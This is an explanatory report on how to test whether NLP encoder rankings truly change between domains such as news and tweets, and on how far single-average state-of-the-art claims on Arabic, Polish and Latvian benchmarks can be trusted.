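To show that two encoders change places between domains, a researcher needs a confidence interval for the gap between them in each domain, and the two intervals must lie on opposite sides of zero. Suppose encoder A leads B by 3.0 points on news and trails it by 1.2 on tweets, with a standard error of 1 point in each domain. The interval for A's lead runs from 1.0 to 5.0 on news and from −3.2 to 0.8 on tweets, so A is better on news, but the two may be equal on tweets. The gap changes by 4.2 points between domains, with a standard error of 1.4, so the interval for the change runs from 1.4 to 7.0. A's lead has clearly changed, but the reversal is unproved. Papers that report a reversal often have evidence only that the gap changed.

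The random draw should keep related examples together, as they were in the original data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six, each sharing the same background reading. Drawing whole groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, though the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 draws. Tweets about one event or by one user also form groups, as do sentences from one news article.

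A researcher can include the noise from fine-tuning by drawing one of the repeated runs at random for each encoder before drawing the posts. Conclusions about a whole domain also depend on which datasets are in the benchmark. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) addresses this for MTEB, a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. The researchers redrew both the tasks and the prompts 1,000 times and reported a range of ranks for each model. Some models' ranges overlapped, both at the top of the table and at the bottom.

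Overlaps like these are common between neighbouring systems. In PolyRoute, exact tests separated 55 of 78 pairs of systems, and one pair they could not separate was 4.7 points apart. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which covers a contest in detecting false statements by models that read images, concludes from 25,000 draws that the order of neighbouring teams is often not robust. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) ranks models by how well they play a guessing game. Two of its mid-ranked models changed places in 4 of 10 scenarios, although the bootstrap gave a 93% chance that the higher-ranked one was better overall. Each scenario had a tenth of the games, which made the intervals about three times as wide. We should expect swaps between such small subsets even if the models' real order never changes.

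### Tests over several datasets

An interval computed from one news set and one Twitter set applies only to those two sets. For a claim about news and tweets in general, each dataset counts as one observation. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed ways to combine results across datasets and warned against plain averages, because scores on different datasets may not be comparable and one extreme score can outweigh the rest. For example, XLM-R Base has the third-best average on three of the four Arabic news sets, but including the fourth, broadcast news, drops its average to last.

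The sign test uses only the number of datasets each encoder wins. If two encoders are equally good, each dataset is a coin toss, so the chance that one of them wins all N is 2 × (1/2)^N. That is 12.5% for four datasets and 3.1% for six. AraBERT beat MARBERT on all four news datasets for named entity recognition, but even four wins out of four are not significant at the usual 5% level.

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also accounts for the size of each win. A researcher ranks the differences between two models' scores on each dataset from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks separately for each model's wins. The table does this for AraBERT and MARBERT on named entities and news topics. It counts the three versions of Arabic News Text as one dataset because they contain the same articles. It omits the four question-answering tests because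 MARBERT's short training passages may explain its scores on them.

| Formal dataset | AraBERT's lead | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Names, ACE 2003 broadcast news | +12.89 | 7 |
| Names, ANERcorp | +8.49 | 6 |
| Names, ACE 2004 newswire | +4.01 | 5 |
| Topic, Arabic News Text | +1.45 | 4 |
| Names, ACE 2003 newswire | +0.33 | 3 |
| Topic, Khaleej | +0.20 | 1.5 |
| Topic, OSAC | −0.20 | 1.5 |

AraBERT's ranks add up to 26.5 and MARBERT's to 1.5. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 4.7% of the time, just under the 5% threshold. The sign test gives 12.5% because it counts only AraBERT's six wins out of seven and ignores how small its one loss was. The result is fragile, since adding the sentiment dataset AWATIF, which is mostly formal text and favours MARBERT by 6 points, raises the probability from 4.7% to 16%.

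The evidence on tweets is firmer. MARBERT won all eight social meaning tasks, which come from six separate collections. If the two models were equally likely to win on each collection, one of them would win all six 3.1% of the time. AraBERT's lead on formal text, by contrast, depends on which datasets count as formal.

To compare more than two encoders, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which uses each encoder's average rank over the datasets. If it finds a difference somewhere, the Nemenyi test gives the gap in average rank that any two encoders need:

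critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of encoders, N is the number of datasets, and q is a value from a table, 2.850 for six encoders at the 5% level. On the eight Arabic tweet tasks, the Friedman statistic is 25.0, well above the threshold of 11.1. The critical difference is 2.850 × √(42/48) = 2.67. MARBERT's average rank is 1.1, compared with 2.8 for ARBERT, 3.3 for XLM-R Large and 4.1 for AraBERT. MARBERT is therefore significantly better than AraBERT but not ARBERT or XLM-R Large, even though it came first on seven of the eight tasks.

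Many papers instead run a significance test on each dataset and count the wins that pass. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, showed how often this goes wrong. They simulated two equally good systems on 100 datasets, and in 96% of the simulations the count credited one system with at least one real win. Their alternative estimates the number of datasets on which a system is truly better, with at most a 5% chance of an estimate that is too high. For each number u, it combines the results into one probability:

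p(at least u of N) = (N − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value)

The estimate is the largest u for which this value, and the value for every smaller u, is at most 0.05. Dror and colleagues applied this method to two programs that analyze sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven genres that include newswire, telephone conversations and web text. Mate scored higher on all seven. The two smallest p-values were 0.0046 and 0.0376, so the formula gives 7 × 0.0046 = 0.03 for at least one genre and 6 × 0.0376 = 0.23 for at least two. Only the first is at most 0.05, so the estimate is one genre.

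That formula is valid even if the datasets are related. If they are independent, a second method is more sensitive because it also pools the larger p-values, and seven small leads in the same direction are together better evidence than any one of them. This method puts the number at five. To test for a reversal between news and tweets, a researcher would run the count twice, once for each encoder's wins in the domain where it does better, and require at least one real win in each count.

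### How much rankings usually move

*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) provides a reference point for what counts as a large change. Frank and Afli ranked 11 embedding models on 19 English datasets, then ranked the models again after a generative model had rewritten the texts in eight ways, keeping the task, labels and underlying content the same. Tau between the two rankings averaged 0.555, so about 22% of model pairs changed order.

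Rewriting formal text as informal text and vice versa, the change most like a move from news to tweets, gave a tau of 0.67. Translation gave 0.39, partly because some of the models were trained only on English. To check for noise, Frank and Afli repeated the rewriting three times. For every kind of rewriting, the rankings from the three repeats agreed more with each other than with the original ranking. However, the casual text was a chatbot's imitation, not a sample of real tweets.

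| Rankings compared | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Arabic encoders, news and Twitter | −0.07 |
| Arabic encoders, two news sets | 0.20 |
| Page-reading programs, two of nine page types (Afolabi and Lee) | 0.48 |
| Embedding models, original and rewritten English (Frank and Afli) | 0.56 |
| Page-reading programs, digital pages and scans of them (Afolabi and Lee) | 0.80 |
| Table prediction, two separate sets of 54 tables (*STRABLE*) | 0.86 |

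The figures are only roughly comparable, because tau is higher when the systems differ more in quality and when each ranking is based on more data. Each Arabic ranking is based on one dataset and one run, which helps explain why the rankings disagree even within news.

An unchanged ranking can hide changes in the gaps between models. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, ranked six chatbot models by human preferences, once with labels from experts and once with labels from crowd workers. The two rankings were identical, although the groups picked opposite winners in 9% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous. Changing the group typically moved the gap between two models by 2.6 points. One pair of adjacent models was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha calculated that at least one model would change place 28% of the time with six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with twenty,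 if the models were spread evenly over the same range of scores.

The study concerns annotators, but the same arithmetic applies to domains and any other source of small shifts. If six encoders keep their order between news and tweets, that is little evidence that a leaderboard of fifty would do the same. Conversely, a single swap between neighbours on a leaderboard of twenty leaves tau at 0.99, so finding that some model moved is much weaker than finding that the ranking changed.

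### Predicting a ranking without full testing

Fine-tuning every candidate several times in every domain takes a lot of computation. Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence > Intuition*, tested a shortcut, LogME, on seven encoders and ten tasks. A researcher runs the labelled texts through each encoder without fine-tuning it and measures how well a linear model could predict the labels from the resulting vectors. LogME averages this fit over all possible linear models, weighted by how plausible they are, because the single best-fitting one would overfit. The encoder with the highest LogME score should perform best after fine-tuning.

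LogME correlated positively with the encoders' final scores in 30 of 32 setups, and a weighted version of tau was above 0.41 in 20 of the 32. Bassignana and colleagues translate a value of 0.41 into a 71% chance that the higher-ranked of two encoders is the better one. LogME correctly favoured an encoder trained on tweets for a task on tweets about airlines. It also did better than most of the 12 researchers who ranked the encoders from experience.

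LogME's predictions get worse once the whole encoder is fine-tuned, which is the usual practice, because fine-tuning changes the vectors that LogME measured. It is about 86 times as fast as full fine-tuning, so it suits cutting a long list of encoders to a few worth testing properly. It still requires labelled examples from the new domain.

Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tried to answer a different question without labels. They kept the classifier fixed and ranked domains by its estimated accuracy in each. A second model predicted which texts the classifier would get wrong, and they estimated accuracy from the share of predicted errors. They then compared the estimated ranking with the true one, using a rank correlation that, like tau, runs from −1 to 1.

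Gemma 3, a generative model, was the best error predictor for offensive language in tweets from 15 US cities, with an average correlation of 0.64. For the sentiment of Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, it scored −0.02, and the best other predictor reached only 0.39. The classifiers' accuracy varied less between product categories (a standard deviation of 1.5 points) than between cities (2.8 points), so small errors in the estimates were enough to change the order. Artificially widening the differences raised the correlations from about 0.2 to 0.8.

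## What a single state-of-the-art claim can support

A state-of-the-art claim is the statement that a model is the best known on a task or benchmark. Developers usually back it with one average over many tests, which can hide a reversal in rankings between domains. In 2021, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues claimed that MARBERT-v2, the version of MARBERT with extra training on formal text, had the top score on their Arabic benchmark. Their test table shows how much such a claim depends on the mix of domains in the average.

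### How an average fixes the mix of domains

The overall score combines eight results, three from dialect identification and one each from sentiment, social meaning, news topics, named entities and question answering. Each result is the average of two measures, usually accuracy and F1. The table covers five of the seven encoders. Its third column averages the three dialect results first, so dialect counts only once. The last two columns give F1 on the social meaning tasks, which use tweets, and average F1 on news topics, named entities and question answering. That second group is mostly formal text, but its named entity result includes one set of tweets.

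| Encoder | Overall score | Overall, dialect counted once | Social meaning | Topics, names and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT-v2 | 77.40 | 78.65 | 77.13 | 76.11 |
| XLM-R Large | 76.55 | 78.43 | 73.00 | 77.15 |
| ARBERT | 76.07 | 77.28 | 74.22 | 75.76 |
| MARBERT | 75.99 | 76.75 | 77.13 | 70.58 |
| AraBERT | 73.91 | 75.08 | 72.03 | 75.75 |

Counting dialect once keeps the five encoders in the same order but cuts MARBERT-v2's lead over XLM-R Large from 0.85 points to 0.21. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues describe the score as an average over task clusters. There are six clusters, so counting dialect once arguably fits their description better.

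MARBERT leads AraBERT by 5.1 points on social meaning and trails it by 5.2 on the formal tasks. If a benchmark gives the formal tasks a weight w and social meaning the rest, then

score = w × formal score + (1 − w) × social score

break-even w = social lead / (social lead + formal lead)

AraBERT and MARBERT break even when formal tasks carry 49.6% of the benchmark's weight, and AraBERT wins above that. Question answering accounts for much of AraBERT's lead, and MARBERT's short pre-training passages may have hurt it there. Without question answering, the break-even weight rises to 62.0%.

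| Weight of formal tasks | AraBERT | MARBERT | AraBERT, no question answering | MARBERT, no question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.0 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| 50% | 73.9 | 73.9 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| 75% | 74.8 | 72.2 | 81.4 | 80.4 |

MARBERT's published average is 2.1 points higher than AraBERT's, and 1.9 of those points come from the sentiment result. MARBERT leads by 15 points on sentiment, but it led by only 6.3 on average when the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on each of the 17 sentiment datasets separately. For six of the seven encoders, the sentiment score also matches the development split score to two decimals, although the development split has only about a seventh as many examples. One of the two tables probably contains copied figures, so MARBERT's overall lead is less certain than it looks.

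In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured how often the choice of tasks changes the winner. They used the scores of 55 models on the eight SuperGLUE tasks to rank the models on every possible selection of four tasks. The 70 selections produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orders for the top three.

A plain average also lets one task make up for all the others. In an average of eight results, a model that trails by one point can catch up by gaining eight points on a single task. Similarly, MARBERT-v2 leads the original MARBERT by 1.4 points overall, and its 12.3-point gain on question answering alone added 1.5 points to its average. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that the plain average is still the default in GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU (a test of chatbot models in 57 subjects), despite warnings like Demšar's.

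### Effect size, win rate and breakdown point

Readers may take a state-of-the-art claim to mean more than the best average. They may assume that the lead is large, that the model wins on most tasks and that no handful of tasks decides the result. Oh (2026), in *Position*, tests each assumption with figures that researchers already have. For two models, take the winner's lead on each dataset, counting it as negative where the winner loses:

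effect size = average lead / standard deviation of the leads

win rate = datasets won / all datasets

breakdown point = fewest datasets whose removal ends the overall lead / all datasets

Oh calls a comparison fragile if the effect size is at most 0.2, the win rate at most 60% or the breakdown point at most 20%. These limits are lenient, since a model can exceed all three and still lose on more than a third of the datasets.

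Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables and time series, comparing every pair among the top 20 models (or 14, where fewer were available). On average, 54% of the pairs failed at least one test. The rate ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a time-series benchmark, and was below half on both leaderboards for chatbot models. Failing pairs were more common near the top, where developers make their claims. On MMLU, 53% of pairs among the ten best models failed, compared with 20% among the best 60.

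Oh's table shows fragility rates from 35% to 75% when the required win rate is lowered to 50%, which contradicts the paper's statement that fragility stays above 50% on all ten benchmarks even with the most lenient single threshold. The average is still near half, so the broad finding holds. Adding tasks did not reduce fragility, as the rate was 30% with a random seven of MMLU's subjects and 39% with all 57.

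Applied to the Arabic benchmark, the tests give different verdicts depending on how often dialect counts.

| Comparison | Dialect counts | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT over AraBERT | three times | 0.30 | 63% | 25% |
| MARBERT over AraBERT | once | 0.21 | 50% | 17% |
| MARBERT-v2 over XLM-R Large | three times | 0.42 | 88% | 25% |
| MARBERT-v2 over XLM-R Large | once | 0.14 | 83% | 17% |

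Both leads pass all three tests on the eight published results but fail two if the dialect results count as one. MARBERT-v2 beats XLM-R Large on seven of the eight results, but four of those wins are by less than a quarter of a point, and it would trail on net without the dialect results.

The tests also do not show whether a model's wins depend on domain. All five of MARBERT's wins are on sentiment, social meaning and dialect, and all three losses are on the mostly formal tasks, but its 63% would be the same if the wins were scattered at random. Oh acknowledges that the diagnostics cannot distinguish a benchmark of very different tasks from weak evidence. Telling them apart requires the separate task scores.

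### Equal averages, different strengths

For example, *Polish ModernBERT* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues, September 2026) compared a new encoder with Polish RoBERTa-v2, an older one of similar size. The table gives scores for the large versions of both, which take at most 512 tokens of input. Each score is an average over five fine-tuning runs.

| Group of tests | RoBERTa-v2 | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
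| KLEJ, a general Polish benchmark (9 tasks) | 88.69 | 88.48 |
| Finance (6 tasks) | 87.90 | 88.18 |
| Other tasks (10) | 83.58 | 83.60 |
| **All 25** | **86.46** | **86.46** |
| Long documents (5 tasks) | 70.49 | 73.58 |
| **All 30** | **83.80** | **84.31** |

RoBERTa-v2 and ModernBERT tie to the second decimal on the first 25 tasks. RoBERTa-v2 scores higher on the general benchmark and ModernBERT on finance, but only by about 0.2 to 0.3 points, which is similar to how much the overall average varies between runs. The gaps are larger on individual tasks. ModernBERT is 2.2 points better at finding names, and RoBERTa-v2 is 1.9 points better on one test of how two sentences relate.

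The tie breaks only when Perełkiewicz and colleagues add five long-document tests they assembled themselves, four of them on legal cases. These tests also change which model leads among the versions that read up to 8,192 tokens. RoBERTa leads on the 25 tasks by 86.69 to 86.43, and ModernBERT leads on all 30 by 85.11 to 84.89. At the large size, the claim of best overall performance therefore depends on how much long legal text the average includes. At the smaller size, ModernBERT leads with or without the added tests.

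The two encoders perform almost equally on the four social media tasks, averaging 79.81 and 79.83 and winning two tasks each. Someone labelling Polish posts could reasonably choose by speed. ModernBERT takes 0.69 milliseconds per text on a high-end chip, while RoBERTa-v2 takes 1.29.

The choice of benchmark can also influence what a model learns from. Perełkiewicz and colleagues chose the training recipe for their smaller model by its average score on KLEJ's validation data. In the last stage they trained the model on extra Wikipedia text, legal text and consumer reviews, and the KLEJ average rose from 85.62 to 86.62. Three of KLEJ's nine tasks use reviews. The researchers also changed the masking rate and learning rate at the same time, so the new text may not explain the whole gain.

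A state-of-the-art claim can be sound overall and still mislead some users. Znotins (2026), in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, found that a DeBERTaV3-style encoder with 111 million parameters had the strongest overall results, ahead of models up to five times its size. It was also the best encoder at classifying the sentiment of tweets, with a macro-averaged F1 of 69.3 against 66.1 for the largest new ModernBERT. But on questions about Wikipedia articles, that ModernBERT scored 73.6 and the DeBERTaV3-style encoder scored 69.2. Both gaps exceed the spread between runs, so a developer building a question-answering tool has reason to choose the ModernBERT over the model with the best overall results.

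### Arguments for a single number

Scores for each domain are as comparable as a single average, provided that the settings match. Comparability comes from running the same tests in the same way, and averaging the results adds nothing to it. Comparability is still the best argument for a single number, because it lets researchers compare a new encoder with one from another laboratory without rerunning dozens of tests. Even critics of shared benchmarks accept that they have driven much of the field's progress.

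A second argument for averaging is that developers of a general encoder do not know who will use it or on what text, so rewarding models that do reasonably well everywhere seems the safe choice. However, an average still assumes a particular mix of domains, and formal tasks make up three of the eight results in the Arabic benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues object that averaging favours all-rounders over specialists, although many users need a model for only one job.

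Researchers can also test whether an average predicts results on new kinds of text. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. The correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for planning (20 teams) but −0.13 for carrying out the plans (13 teams), though the second figure is uncertain, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45. They propose judging rankings by how well they predict the order on data outside the benchmark. One of their tests, which would suit encoders, ranks the models on all domains but one, checks the order on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. They have not yet run the full study.

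The third argument is convenience. An engineer with a deadline wants one answer, and Oh agrees that the top-ranked model is often a reasonable choice. In some benchmarks, how the average is calculated hardly affects the ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how chatbot models use financial tools, ranks 13 models by the average of nine measures. Dropping any one measure changed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models (Kendall's tau of at least 0.974).

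On the Arabic benchmark, someone labelling tweets who tried only the top two encoders would test MARBERT-v2 and XLM-R Large. They would miss MARBERT, which ranks fourth but beats the much larger XLM-R Large by 4.1 points on social meaning. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argue in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* that no ranking can satisfy everyone, because users value accuracy, speed and size differently. An average is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but for users who know their domain, results from that domain are better evidence.

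### Other ways to report results

| Method | What it costs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for each domain | A longer table, no single winner, and enough tests in each domain | Differences between tasks within a domain |
| Worst-domain score | Sensitivity to one hard or faulty test | How well the model does everywhere else |
| Average with stated weights | Agreement on the weights | Reversals between domains |
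| Claim limited to named domains | A less impressive headline | Results in every other domain |

Reporting a score for each domain preserves the most information. The Arabic paper already had these scores, and two columns were enough to show the reversal between MARBERT and AraBERT. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a domain. "Social media" would combine the Polish tests that RoBERTa-v2 won with those that ModernBERT won, and the resulting tie would hide both results. A score for a small domain, based on one short test set, is mostly noise.

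The worst-domain score suits a system that must not fail on any kind of text. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky favour reporting the result for the worst-off group because this gives developers a reason to improve that result. But scores on different tasks are hard to compare, and the minimum usually comes from the hardest test, whether or not the model is unusually weak there. Ranking each Arabic encoder by the lower of its two columns puts AraBERT (72.03) above MARBERT (70.58), but leaving out question answering puts MARBERT ahead by 77.13 to 72.03.

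Measuring each encoder's shortfall from the best score in each column avoids that problem. MARBERT-v2's largest shortfall is 1.0 point, compared with 2.9 for ARBERT and 4.1 for XLM-R Large, so it looks like the best all-rounder. Its social meaning F1 is somewhat doubtful, because it matches MARBERT's to two decimals although MARBERT-v2's accuracy is 6 points lower. On the development split, its F1 was 2.1 points below MARBERT's. If the gap were that large on the test split, MARBERT-v2's largest shortfall would still be the smallest.

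When a score gives extra weight to bad results, a few tests can determine the ranking. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a benchmark of 498 tasks in which coding agents try to make software faster. The benchmark's score, like F1, uses a harmonic mean, which low values dominate. For one model, a single task carried 33.6% of the total weight, compared with 0.2% if all tasks had counted equally.

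Stating the weights makes the assumed mix of tasks visible. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, averages the tasks within each of six domains and then weights the domains equally, regardless of how many tasks each has. Equal weights are still a choice, and a developer who sets weights after seeing the results can favour a particular model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky would let users set the weights and rerank the models. Publishing the break-even weight is easier. If readers know that MARBERT beats AraBERT as long as formal tasks make up less than half of the work, they can judge whether that condition holds for their own use.

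Limiting a claim to named domains requires no extra computation. Oh suggests using phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" and reporting win rates and effect sizes. When the top models score close together, a paper can also name a leading group instead of one winner. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a test of AI agents that build 3D games, drew 100,000 random samples of its tasks and found a stable leading group but no fixed order within it.

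Authors competing for publication have reason to avoid modest wording, which puts a paper at a disadvantage beside bolder ones. Oh therefore argues that conferences should ask authors to match their claims to their evidence. State-of-the-art claims may already be declining in language research. By Oh's count, the share of abstracts that mention the state of the art at ACL, a leading conference in the field, fell from 33% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS, it rose slightly, from 25% to 28%.

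A claim can also be too narrow, because almost any model is the best at something if the domain is small enough. Oh cites earlier work on time-series forecasting in which the choice of datasets alone could make a large share of methods look like the best. Naming the domain before running the tests guards against this, as does listing the rival models, the datasets and the number of runs. For MARBERT, the evidence supports the claim that in 2021, among six encoders fine-tuned once each, it had the highest F1 on seven of eight social meaning tasks, all of them on Arabic tweets.
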